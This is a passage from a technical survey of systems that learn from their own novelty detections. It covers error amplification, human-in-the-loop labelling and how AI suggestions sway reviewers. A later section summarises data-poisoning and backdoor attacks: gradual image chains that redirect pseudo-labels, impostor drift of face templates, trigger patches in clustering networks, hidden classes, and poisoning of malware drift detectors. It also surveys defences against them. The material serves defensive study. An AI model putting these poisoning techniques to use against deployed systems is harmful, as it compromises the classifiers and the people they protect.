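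Other internal measures have the same weakness. Tent trains a model to make confident predictions, so high confidence would not show that the model was still accurate. NELL promoted beliefs at a similar rate in all three periods while its precision fell by a third, and people found the decline only by checking a sample.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the general problem as the difference between consistency and correctness. A system that learns alone can check whether its conclusions fit together, but they may fit together because they share an error. Under some conditions, agreement does reveal accuracy. Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right more often than chance, and their errors are independent. If classifiers 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of inputs on which they agree is

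a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The agreement rates of the three pairs of classifiers give three equations, which can be solved for the three unknown accuracies without true labels. If each classifier is 80% accurate and errs independently, every pair agrees on 68% of inputs, and the equations correctly give 80%. But if all three make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every input, and the equations give 100%. Training on shared pseudo-labels makes classifiers more likely to make the same mistakes, as with the persistent cookies.

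One version allows for some dependence between errors. On 15 NELL categories, its estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average. NELL did not yet use this version to monitor itself when Mitchell and colleagues described the system in 2018.

### What a fixed test set can show

A fixed set of human-labelled inputs, kept out of training, avoids this circularity. Because the inputs and labels stay the same, any change in the score comes from the model. Such a set can show that the system has forgotten an original class, that it now assigns members of an old class to a new one, or that the detector flags familiar inputs as novel more often.

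A score can also fall without any damage to the model, because the model now has more classes to choose from or has adapted to newer inputs. Answers can also go out of date. Carlson and colleagues counted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, as correct.

As the system creates new classes, a test set made before deployment covers less and less of what it does. Happy, for example, ended its CIFAR-100 tests far more accurate on the original classes than on those it had discovered, and such a test set would have measured only its accuracy on the original classes. The set also contains no examples of classes that appeared later, so it cannot show whether a discovered class is real or how many new inputs the detector missed.

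Aljundi and colleagues could measure detection of unseen classes because they had labels for every class in advance. To measure this in deployment, people have to label recent inputs, including some that the system accepted as known. Even NELL's long evaluation left out all 62 relations that the system had proposed and added since it started. It covered 31 categories and relations, all from NELL's initial list.

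## Does asking people to label selected inputs break the loop?

Human labels can keep a system's mistakes out of its training data, but only for inputs that people see and label correctly. In tests on images and malware, labelling about 1% of new inputs made systems much more accurate, but these tests assumed perfect labels. If a system confidently mistakes a new class for an old one, people may never see those inputs.

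### How a system chooses what people label

In active learning, a system chooses which inputs people label, usually within a fixed budget. It trains on those labels, then chooses again with the updated model.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example of how many labels a learner can save by choosing which inputs people label. Suppose all inputs lie on a line, with negative inputs below some unknown point and positive inputs above it. Finding that point with an error rate of at most ε takes about 1/ε labels if the inputs are chosen at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the learner always asks about the middle of the remaining range. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about 20 labels instead of about a million. Savings on real data are usually far smaller, because the classes overlap and the boundary between them has a more complicated shape.

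Most systems use one of four rules, or a variation on them:

- Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs on which the classifier is least confident. A common score is 1 minus the highest class probability. Some versions instead compare several variants of the same network and pick the inputs on which they disagree.
- Novelty sampling picks the inputs furthest from every known class.
- Diversity sampling picks a varied set, so that every unlabelled input has a labelled one fairly close to it.
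- Random sampling gives every input the same chance and serves as the usual baseline.

Uncertainty sampling and novelty sampling can select different inputs. The fox that a classifier identified as a dog with a probability of 0.96 has an uncertainty score of 0.04, so uncertainty sampling would select a blurred photograph that could be either a cat or a dog rather than the fox. Novelty sampling would select the fox only if the network's features placed it far from the dogs.

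CUAL, the Intel system described earlier, instead asks people about ambiguous inputs, those near its novelty cut-off.

### CUAL's results

Rios and colleagues tested CUAL on 50 classes from ImageNet-21K (a larger version of ImageNet), 51 kinds of places, ten kinds of land in satellite photographs, and the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. The labelling budget was 1.25% for the first two collections and 0.5% for the others. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds. The entropy baseline chooses images by how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

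| Version | ImageNet-21K | Places | Satellite | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image labelled | 92.4% | 63.3% | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| CUAL, people label ambiguous images | 86.6% | 53.0% | 95.8% | 65.0% |
| CUAL, people label random images | 81.4% | 42.9% | 85.5% | 60.3% |
| CUAL, people label the most novel images | 75.0% | 48.4% | 88.8% | 62.9% |
| CUAL without pseudo-labels | 79.1% | 37.9% | 74.8% | 48.4% |
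| CUAL without pseudo-labels, eight times the budget | 83.6% | 50.3% | 88.3% | 61.3% |
| Random human labels only | 71.9% | 35.6% | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| Entropy baseline, human labels only | 76.1% | 41.7% | 91.0% | 56.2% |
| Entropy baseline with pseudo-labels | 61.7% | 34.7% | 83.6% | 46.9% |

Labelling ambiguous images worked best on all four collections. Labelling the most novel images beat random choice on three but did 6.4 points worse than random choice on ImageNet-21K. One likely reason is that CUAL can already label many of its most novel-looking images correctly, so human labels on them add little. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.3 points when the system made all its selections in one pass instead of several.

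Pseudo-labels contributed even more than the choice of images. Without them, CUAL lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-21K and between 15 and 21 on the other collections, and eight times as many human labels did not make up the difference. On the satellite photographs, having people label only ambiguous images gave 74.8%, compared with 84.4% for random images. A classifier trained only on borderline images gets few typical examples of each class. In the full system, pseudo-labels probably supply those examples while people label the borderline images.

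In the entropy baseline, however, adding pseudo-labels reduced accuracy by 14.4 points on ImageNet-21K and by 7 to 9 points elsewhere, even though people labelled just as many images. Entropy measures how unsure a classifier is about an image's class, which is a poor indicator of whether the class is new. Most images in each batch belonged to old classes, so a confident prediction could easily give a new class's label to an image from an old one. CUAL's score also includes the distance from the old classes, which keeps many of these images from being pseudo-labelled. A small number of human labels therefore doesn't make pseudo-labelling safe if the system chooses its pseudo-labels badly.

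CUAL also did worse when more classes arrived at once. On ImageNet-21K, its accuracy fell from 90.7% with one new class per round to 83.6% with seven, while a system given every label lost only one point.

### Saving analysts' time in malware detection

Malware detection allows a longer test because programs arrive in date order over several years. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then had analysts label a fixed number of apps each month and retrained the detector on the growing set.

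Their detector represents each app as a point. Training pulls apps from the same malware family close together, keeps all malware loosely grouped within a distance m, and pushes harmless apps at least 2m away from malware. To decide whether an analyst should see a new app, the system provisionally accepts its own prediction and checks how well it fits the app's nearest neighbours in the training set, whose true labels it knows. If d is the distance to a neighbour, the score is

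average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label
\+ average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label
\+ a term for the classifier's own uncertainty

Suppose m is 1 and the system predicts that an app is harmless, but its malicious neighbours are 0.5 away. Those neighbours add 1.5 to the score. If they were 2 or more away, they would add nothing. The score can be high even when the classifier is confident in a wrong answer, because the neighbours' labels came from people, not the model.

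On the APIGraph dataset, with 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.86% of harmless apps. The new method missed 9% and flagged 0.48%. It also reached an F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month, about 1% of a month's apps, while the best earlier method needed 400.

ADAPT, which used no new human labels, reached an F1 of only 73.2% on the same dataset with XGBoost. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used a different kind of model, and theirs also outscored XGBoost retrained on every true label. Still, the gap suggests that a few dozen well-chosen labels a month can help more than many pseudo-labels.

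The results were weaker on newer apps from 2019 to 2021. With 50 labels a month, the new method still missed 28% of malware, while the best earlier method missed 49%. Li, Iyengar and colleagues argue that retraining on a few labelled samples works poorly unless the model also learns features that stay the same as malware changes.

No selection rule was best in every test. On APIGraph, with 200 labels a month, a simple linear classifier missed 14% of malware with uncertainty sampling and 22% with novelty sampling. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt both methods around neural networks, the system missed less malware with novelty sampling (12%) than with uncertainty sampling (16%).

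These experiments simulated analysts by using labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The newer dataset included only apps that more than 15 programs had flagged or that none had. This left out the disputed apps, which real analysts would probably find hardest to label.

### Confirming or rejecting the system's decision

People can also give simpler feedback. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2023), an object detector decides whether each object in a photograph belongs to a known class, and people only confirm or reject that decision, without naming the object or drawing a box around it. A small network called ICONP learns from this feedback, while the object detector stays unchanged.

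ICONP first trained on known and unknown objects from the place where it would operate. At a setting that accepted 95% of known objects, its false positive rate, the share of unknown objects it accepted as known, was then 40.4%. After several sessions of feedback, the rate fell to 25.0%. On a larger pair of datasets, it fell from 65.6% to 41.5%. The test objects belonged to classes that had not appeared in any session, so the system had learned something general about unknown objects.

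Caldarella and colleagues put the reduction in false positives at about 64%. That figure appears to compare ICONP's final result with a standard detector that had no such training and accepted 69.6% of unknown objects. The feedback sessions alone cut false positives by about 38%.

The results also depended on how the system used the feedback. An ordinary classifier given the same feedback improved by only 2.5 percentage points on the smaller pair of datasets. ICONP, by contrast, first learns to place known objects close together and away from unknown ones, then draws the boundary between them.

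In this design, people check the objects the system accepts as well as those it rejects, so they can correct it when it classifies an unknown object as a known one. They couldn't correct these mistakes if they saw only the inputs the system flagged. But checking every decision would be impractical for a system that handles thousands of inputs a day.

### The inputs that people never see

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tests systems under this restriction. A system learns to identify 100 authors from their product reviews, then receives 20,000 more reviews, half of them by 100 new authors. It is told who wrote a new author's review only if it flagged that review as novel.

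When the best detector flagged 10,000 reviews, it caught between 55 and 95 of each new author's 100 reviews. The system later tended to recognise an author better if more of that author's reviews had been flagged. A system could get every label by flagging everything, but it would then fail to recognise the authors it had already learned.

The detector in that test flagged some, but not all, of each new author's reviews. Detection can be much less even on other data. The malware classifier described at the start flagged almost all the WannaCry files it was tested on but only a fifth of the Vobfus files. If analysts labelled a random 5% of the flagged files, they would see about five times as many from WannaCry as from Vobfus, although Vobfus is the family that most needs correction.

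Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case. In June 2014, both their detector and the best earlier one missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up 47% of the malware they missed that month. Their selection method sent some Mecor samples to the simulated analysts, and their detector's F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 by July. The earlier detector used uncertainty sampling, which selected no Mecor samples, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year even though the simulated analysts were labelling 200 apps a month.

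Dasgupta calls the underlying problem sampling bias and shows that more labels may not cure it. Consider inputs in four groups along a line:

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The classifier must use a single cut-off and classify everything to its right as positive. A small initial sample is likely to come entirely from groups 1 and 4, which puts the first cut-off near the middle, in group 3. Uncertainty sampling then selects only inputs near the cut-off for labelling, so every later label comes from group 3. The classifier settles on a cut-off in the middle of that group and gets all of group 2 wrong, for an error of 5%. A cut-off between groups 1 and 2 would get only the left half of group 3 wrong, for an error of 2.5%.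 The classifier never finds this better cut-off, even with unlimited labels, because it classifies group 2 as negative with high confidence, so those inputs are never selected for labelling.

Dasgupta describes a remedy in which the learner keeps every classifier that still fits the labels reasonably well, instead of only the best one, and asks for a label whenever they disagree. In the example, some of the remaining cut-offs would lie to the left of group 2 and others to the right, so the learner would ask about that group. The method comes with a guarantee, but only if the data don't change over time and the set of possible labels is fixed. If the only possible labels are "cat" and "dog", the classifiers may all label a fox as a dog, and the learner would again not ask.

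CUAL's rule partly solves this, since people also label images just below the cut-off. But they still don't label an image of a new class if the system confidently scores it as old. Finding such images requires auditing a random sample of the inputs the system accepted, and the sample has to be fairly large if few of those inputs are new.

### Labels that teach the system little

Selection can also fail by choosing the wrong inputs for people to label. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did no better than random selection overall and sometimes did worse.

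They traced the failure to groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", required reading text in the photograph. Others required outside knowledge or had several correct answers. In one of the main datasets, these questions made up 25% to 30% of the pool.

The models remained unsure about these questions even after training on similar ones, so uncertainty sampling kept choosing them. Diversity sampling chose them too, because they looked different from the questions already labeled. Random sampling picked them only in proportion to their share of the pool, which left more of the labeling budget for questions the models could learn from.

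To test this explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn. Active learning then needed a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing only 10% or 25% of the pool helped less. This isn't a practical fix, because they had to train on the whole labelled pool to find out which questions were hard.

Novelty detection carries a similar risk. Corrupted files, badly lit photographs and inputs with no clear answer may look unlike the training data. People could spend much of their time labeling these inputs while a learnable new class remains unlabeled in the buffer.

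### How suggestions sway reviewers

The active-learning experiments above used labels from existing datasets in place of human answers. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they often see the system's proposed label before giving their own. If they tend to accept it, the system's errors enter its training data as human labels.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect the labels people choose. In the study, 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When people worked without suggestions, these majorities agreed with 40% of the themes that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When other people saw GPT-4's themes first, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. People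 accepted most of the suggestions even when the interface told them that the suggestions came from an AI.

The researchers then used the human answers to grade GPT-4. The same model's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided answers and 0.79 against the answers of people who had seen its suggestions. A team that checked its system against answers like the second set would have greatly overestimated its agreement with independent judgement.

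The suggestions also changed how common a theme appeared to be. By majority vote, labellers who worked without suggestions found four quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved the labels. The experiment measured how far labellers moved towards the model's suggestions, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

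*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports how much weight people gave to an AI's estimate and to their own in a pathology experiment where the task had a correct answer. When the AI was closer to the truth, its estimate had a weight of 0.74 and the person's had 0.26. When the AI was further from the truth, its estimate still had a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the person's. Under the fitted model, someone whose own estimate was 20 would answer about 33 after seeing a worse AI estimate of 60.

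Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions, included deliberate errors, and presented them as the work of an AI. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted. A wrong class label is probably more like the last kind, since a reviewer has to know what separates two similar classes to spot it.

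Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors as a result, but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who viewed it favourably. All participants saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without them.

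Errors that come from suggested labels may also be harder for later training to correct. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who reviewed suggested labels made more systematic errors, while people who labelled unaided made more random ones. In the self-training theory discussed earlier, correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh scattered errors but not errors that affect most of a class.

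Having several reviewers doesn't solve this if they all see the same suggestion. *JABER* (2026) warns that methods that treat annotators as independent can count a shared bias as strong evidence and accept a wrong label with high confidence. NELL's components had agreed on "persistent cookies" for much the same reason.

### Does blind labelling help?

In blind labelling, people answer without seeing the system's label, so it can't influence them. This took no extra time in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Unaided people spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, although the second group also had to rate the suggestions.

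A weaker safeguard is to have people record their own answer before they see the system's. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without. The students could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Help from the AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from.

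The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so it could repeat their errors. Baltay and colleagues therefore asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels, the AI's predictions or each other's grades. After discussing their disagreements, the three judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to label. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the apparent benefit had come from the uncertain images.

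The blind grades revealed a problem that was not visible in the original labels, but they were an imperfect standard. The three graders often disagreed before their discussion, and they may simply have been stricter than the people who made the original labels. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show whether recording an answer beforehand made the students more independent.

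Hiding the proposed label may not be enough, because reviewers who know that every input in their queue was flagged as new already have a hint about the answer. Mixing in inputs that the system accepted as known would remove the hint and let reviewers find some of the new inputs that the system missed.

The earlier recursion can show how selection and review combine. Suppose people see a share s of the wrong labels in each round and correct a share c of those they see. The error share then becomes

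eₜ₊₁ = (1 − sc)(a + g · eₜ)

The table uses the earlier values of a = 0.05 and g = 0.9, which gave a long-run error share of 50% without review. The 30% is an assumed figure for a good selection rule, and the correction rates of 82% and 31% are what Beck and colleagues found for the easiest and hardest errors.

| Wrong labels that people see | Share of these they correct | Long-run error share |
|---|---|---|
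| 1.25%, from random selection with CUAL's budget | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 100% | 9% |
| 30% | 82% | 12% |
| 30% | 31% | 25% |

With random selection, a small budget hardly changes the outcome, even if every answer is correct. Good selection makes a large difference, but reviewers who miss most of the errors they see undo much of the gain. The calculation treats all wrong labels as equally likely to reach a person. For a family like Mecor under uncertainty sampling, s is zero, so the quality of the reviewers makes no difference.

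## How can an attacker use the loop to plant training data?

If a system collects unusual inputs and trains on them, anyone who can submit inputs can try to influence what it learns. The loop can amplify errors without an attacker, but an attacker can choose which error it amplifies. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers can rarely reach an existing training database but can often supply new data. Its examples are online malware repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks so researchers can collect samples).

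The malware classifier described at the start creates a new family from as few as ten similar files, and one person could supply all ten. In published experiments, planted data have made systems accept attacks as normal, misclassify chosen inputs and forget earlier classes. The amount needed ranged from 0.1% of the training data to almost all of one batch, partly because the attacks had different aims and relied on different knowledge.

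### Shifting what counts as normal

The earliest work concerned anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied one that monitors traffic in a large computer network. An attacker who adds traffic while the detector is learning can make a later attack look normal. In the experiments, a detector trained on clean data missed 4% of attacks, while one trained with an average of 10% extra traffic on the affected links missed 24%. Slow contamination was harder to notice. When the attacker raised the traffic volume by only 5% a week for three weeks, a later attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection, because the detector learned each week from the previous week's contaminated traffic.

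Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how far such an attack can go. Their detector keeps the average of past inputs as its centre and accepts a new input if it lies within a radius r of that centre. Planted inputs that the detector accepts, but that all lie to one side, pull the centre towards them. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, n the number of inputs the detector starts with, and i the number of planted inputs. The result depends on what the detector does with old data:

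- If it keeps everything, D ≤ ln(1 + i/n). Each planted input counts for less as the collection grows.
- If it keeps only a fixed number of inputs and lets old ones fade as new ones arrive, D = i/n. Every planted input moves the centre equally far.
- If it does the latter but the attacker supplies only a share ν of the new inputs, the average D never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. Normal inputs keep pulling the centre back.

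The table applies these formulas to a detector that starts with 1,000 inputs. In the second and third columns, the attacker supplies every new input.

| Shift of the centre, in radii | Planted inputs needed if all data are kept | Planted inputs needed if old data fade | Share of new inputs needed if old data fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | about 19,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
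| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

Keeping all data therefore gives strong protection, but it also stops the detector from following real changes, which is the reason to keep training it. An attacker can quickly shift a system that adapts quickly to real changes. In simulations where each new input replaced the nearest stored one, the centre still moved steadily, and it moved faster when each input had more features.

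Limiting the attacker's share works much better, although the proof assumes that normal inputs do not drift and that the detector accepts all of them. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), by the same two researchers, adds a bound for a defender who limits false alarms. Once the centre has moved far enough for the detector to accept an attack, the detector will usually start rejecting normal inputs, so a defender who watches for these false alarms can stop the updates.

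When a system trains on the inputs it flags, an attacker's influence depends on their share of those flagged inputs. In the earlier base-rate example, the detector flagged 925 of 10,000 inputs. An attacker who added 100 inputs that all looked novel to the detector would supply about 1% of all inputs but almost 10% of the flagged ones. If those 100 formed their own cluster, they would make up a whole new class.

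### Why guessed labels make poisoning easier

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked image classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The attacker tried to make the trained model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. This worked in 67% of trials when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data (about 50 images on CIFAR-10), and in 91% when the attacker controlled 0.5%. Comparable earlier attacks on fully labelled data, using only correctly labelled images, needed about 1%.

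The attack exploits the way pseudo-labels spread from labelled images to unlabelled ones that resemble them. The attacker plants a series of images that change gradually from a labelled image of one class to the target image, which belongs to another. Each guess is reasonable given the one before, so the target ends up with the first image's label. The hypothetical detector in the discussion of drift accepted 12.4 in the same way, because it had already accepted 10.8 and 11.6.

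A confidence threshold does not prevent this, since the model's confidence grows along the path as training continues. In one run, the model began labeling the starting image correctly after about ten passes through the data and mislabeling the target around the 80th pass. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed the same, so a fixed test set would not have revealed the attack.

More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three most accurate methods but rarely against four older ones, and the newer methods became less vulnerable when Carlini deliberately trained them less well. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including planted data. For one method trained on CIFAR-10, using 4,000 true labels instead of 40 reduced the attack's successes from five trials in eight to one. Against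 FixMatch, the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials with either number of labels.

Most settings had only eight trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The main attack also assumed that the attacker knew at least one labelled training image. Without that knowledge, even with 1% of the data, only about half the attacks produced the intended label, though the target image was mislabelled every time.

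### Biometric templates that update themselves

A face-recognition system stores a template, a set of measurements of its owner's face. Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add new measurements after a successful login. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) examines whether an impostor could use these updates to gain lasting access. In the paper's scenario, the impostor has physical access to the device and one photograph of the owner, and presents a series of disguised faces that gradually become more like the impostor's own. Each accepted face widens the range of faces the system will accept next.

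The researchers simulated this with 1,000 pairs of people and three recognition networks. They counted an attack as successful if, within ten attempts, the system accepted at least half of the impostor's undisguised photographs. More than 70% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew the network and its update rule, compared with about 15% when the attacker had to practise on a different network. The system still recognised its owner almost as well as before, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

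The update rule strongly affected the speed of the attack. Systems that compared a new face with the single closest stored sample were the weakest, accepting over 90% of the impostor's photographs on average after two planted samples. Systems that compared it with the average of all samples took longer to compromise, unless they gave recent samples more weight. With one network, 20% of attacks on the averaging system succeeded within three attempts when all samples counted equally, compared with 86% when recent ones counted more. This fits Kloft and Laskov's result that forgetting old data makes a detector easier to move.

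Lovisotto and colleagues contrast automatic updates with Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, which requires a PIN or password before it updates a template. An impostor who can fool the camera still doesn't know the PIN. They say Apple's FaceID can update after a successful match if the image quality is good enough, or after a failed match if the user promptly enters the correct passcode. In the first case, the match is the only evidence that the new sample belongs to the owner. A PIN provides evidence that planted samples can't change, but entering it adds a step for the user.

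### When people review the most unusual files

Malware detection often combines a classifier with a drift detector, which finds files unlike the training data and sends them to analysts. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both parts together. Their simulated analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files from one month and blocked any malware among them, so malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of the top 500. The Windows month contained 6,212 programs and the Android month contained 4,103 apps, so the analysts inspected 8% and 12% of the files, far more than the budgets of about 1% in most of the active-learning tests.

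The planted files were harmless programs with a hidden pattern, and the analysts correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier could then learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless program and let malware carrying it pass. Perfect human labelling does not stop this attack, because the labels are already correct. Against the classifier alone, the strongest patterns tested succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases, and planting more files helped slightly or not at all. Weaker patterns succeeded in as few as 74% of cases on the Windows data.

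If the system uses a drift detector, planting more files could make the attack less successful. CADE, one of the two detectors tested, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Training pulls harmless files towards a common centre, but the network must also keep them distinct enough to rebuild each one. When many planted files crowd near that centre, there is too little room to keep them distinct, so the network moves files with the attacker's pattern further out. Malware with the same pattern moves out too, so it looks unusual and an analyst sees it.

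In one test with a small autoencoder, increasing the planted files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the disguised malware's average distance from the centre of the harmless data, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder on the same Windows data, the distance fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the network's size, and a defender cannot rely on it.

Several other assumptions limit the result. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data. Every file added at retraining came from the attacker, which isolates the effect of poisoning but is harsher than ordinary use. The analysts made no mistakes. A drift detector that uses the classifier's internal features also tends to make the same errors as the classifier. In related tests without poisoning, such a detector was much easier to evade than one built on a separately trained autoencoder.

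### Damaging a learner through a single batch

Continual learning gives an attacker another opportunity because each update may use data from only one source. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could alter one batch of new classes but had no access to the model or any other batch. The attacker applied ordinary image distortions, such as blur, and left the labels correct.

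Distorting the images in one batch of ten CIFAR-100 classes lowered final accuracy across all 100 classes from 48.8% to 39.1% when the model was trained with a common method for limiting forgetting. The harm spread to classes in clean batches. With a second method, which was less accurate to begin with, accuracy fell by only one point. In a model trained on all the classes at once, the same distorted images hurt only their own classes, because clean images of the other classes were present throughout training.

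Distorting half the classes in the batch lowered accuracy on classes learned afterwards by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 points when all the classes were distorted. The researchers suggest that the model learned to tell the classes apart by whether the images were blurred instead of by what they showed. The attack required altering nearly every image in the affected classes, and it was much weaker when 20% of those images stayed clean. Replaying stored clean images from earlier batches also reduced the damage.

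An attacker who knows more about the model can use less data. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) gave the attacker access to the model and found that a small number of altered images, for example 1% of a later batch, could make the model forget a chosen earlier task. The images kept their correct labels, and data-cleaning filters had more trouble finding them than mislabelled images.

### Poisoning without any labels

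An attacker can also influence which classes a system discovers. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) placed small patches on some of the unlabelled images used to train a clustering network. Such a network learns to represent two altered copies of an image, such as cropped or recoloured versions, in the same way. A patch that survives these alterations is easy to match, so the network comes to rely on it, and the clustering step then groups images that share it.

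The table shows clustering accuracy when 10% of the training images had patches. ImageNet-10 and STL-10 each contain ten varied classes, and ImageNet-Dogs contains 15 dog breeds.

| Collection | Clean network, ordinary images | Poisoned network, ordinary images | Poisoned network, patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 89.5% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| STL-10 | 74.8% | 76.5% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 36.6% | 25.1% | 10.1% |

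The patches alone lowered the clean network's accuracy by at most half a point. On STL-10, the poisoned network performed normally on images without a patch, but did about as well as guessing on images with one. On ImageNet-Dogs, it also did worse on ordinary images at this level of poisoning, though the drop was much smaller at the other levels tested. The attack required poisoning between 5% and 20% of the training set, far more than Carlini's. In the main tests, the attacker also had to know each image's class, because each class had its own patch.

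An attacker can also hide a new class inside a known one. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) gave every training image of an unknown class the label of a known one. On CIFAR-10, the model then assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the known class. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. Testing on known classes cannot detect the change because the test set contains no images of the hidden class. This attacker had to supply wrong labels for thousands of images. A system that labels its own data might produce similar labels without an attacker if its novelty detector missed the class, as the malware classifier did with most of the Vobfus files.

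The paper also proposes inspecting the finished model by searching for inputs that it classifies confidently even though they share little with any known class. This test separated poisoned from clean models with a score of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a harder collection, where 0.5 is chance. The test provides useful evidence, but it is too weak to show on its own that a model is clean.

### Why outlier filters conflict with learning from outliers

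A standard defence against poisoning removes training inputs that look unlike the rest, but a system that learns from novelty is built to keep those inputs. A strict filter would delete members of real new classes along with planted data, and a loose one would keep both. Distance from the known classes cannot separate the two, because a real new malware family and an invented one may be equally unfamiliar.

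Gradual attacks have the opposite advantage, because no single input needs to look unusual when it arrives. A filter also needs mostly clean data to compare against, but Pawlak and colleagues point out that a batch in a continual learner may be almost entirely poisoned. If engineers validate the model on part of that batch, that part is poisoned too, so the model's accuracy on it looks reasonable.

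Other filters look for patterns across inputs. Lovisotto and colleagues' detector checks whether successive updates push a face template in the same direction, as an impostor's updates must. It caught over 99% of attacks after two planted samples. But a new beard or pair of glasses also pushes the template consistently in one direction. When the detector was set to miss malicious updates at the same rate as it wrongly flagged legitimate ones, that rate was 7% to 14%. Changes involving glasses caused the most confusion.

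Carlini's filter tracks how predictions change during training. Ordinary images are influenced by many others, while planted images mostly influence one another. When an attack succeeded in the tests, the filter separated the two groups perfectly. When an attack failed, the filter still found every planted image but also removed 0.1% of the clean ones. The filter roughly doubles training time because the model must train again after the removal, and Carlini expects later attacks to defeat it. The clean images closest to removal were near-duplicates of one another, so a small new class whose members closely resemble each other might look like an attack, although Carlini did not test class discovery.

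In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) change the training instead of removing data. They blur images slightly to weaken hidden patterns, first teach the model which classes an unlabelled image does *not* belong to, and later blend unlabelled images with trusted labelled ones. Across several attacks, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The method relies on carefully inspected labels for every class, which a newly discovered class does not have.

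### Limits on sources, delays and rollbacks

Defences that don't depend on an input's appearance avoid much of this conflict. The simplest is to record who supplied each input, when it arrived and which updates used it. These records let engineers find everything else from the same source after they discover an attack, but they don't show whether an input is safe. In the malware scenario that Yang, Lie and Papernot describe, training files come from public platforms where any user can upload, so the records may identify only an account.

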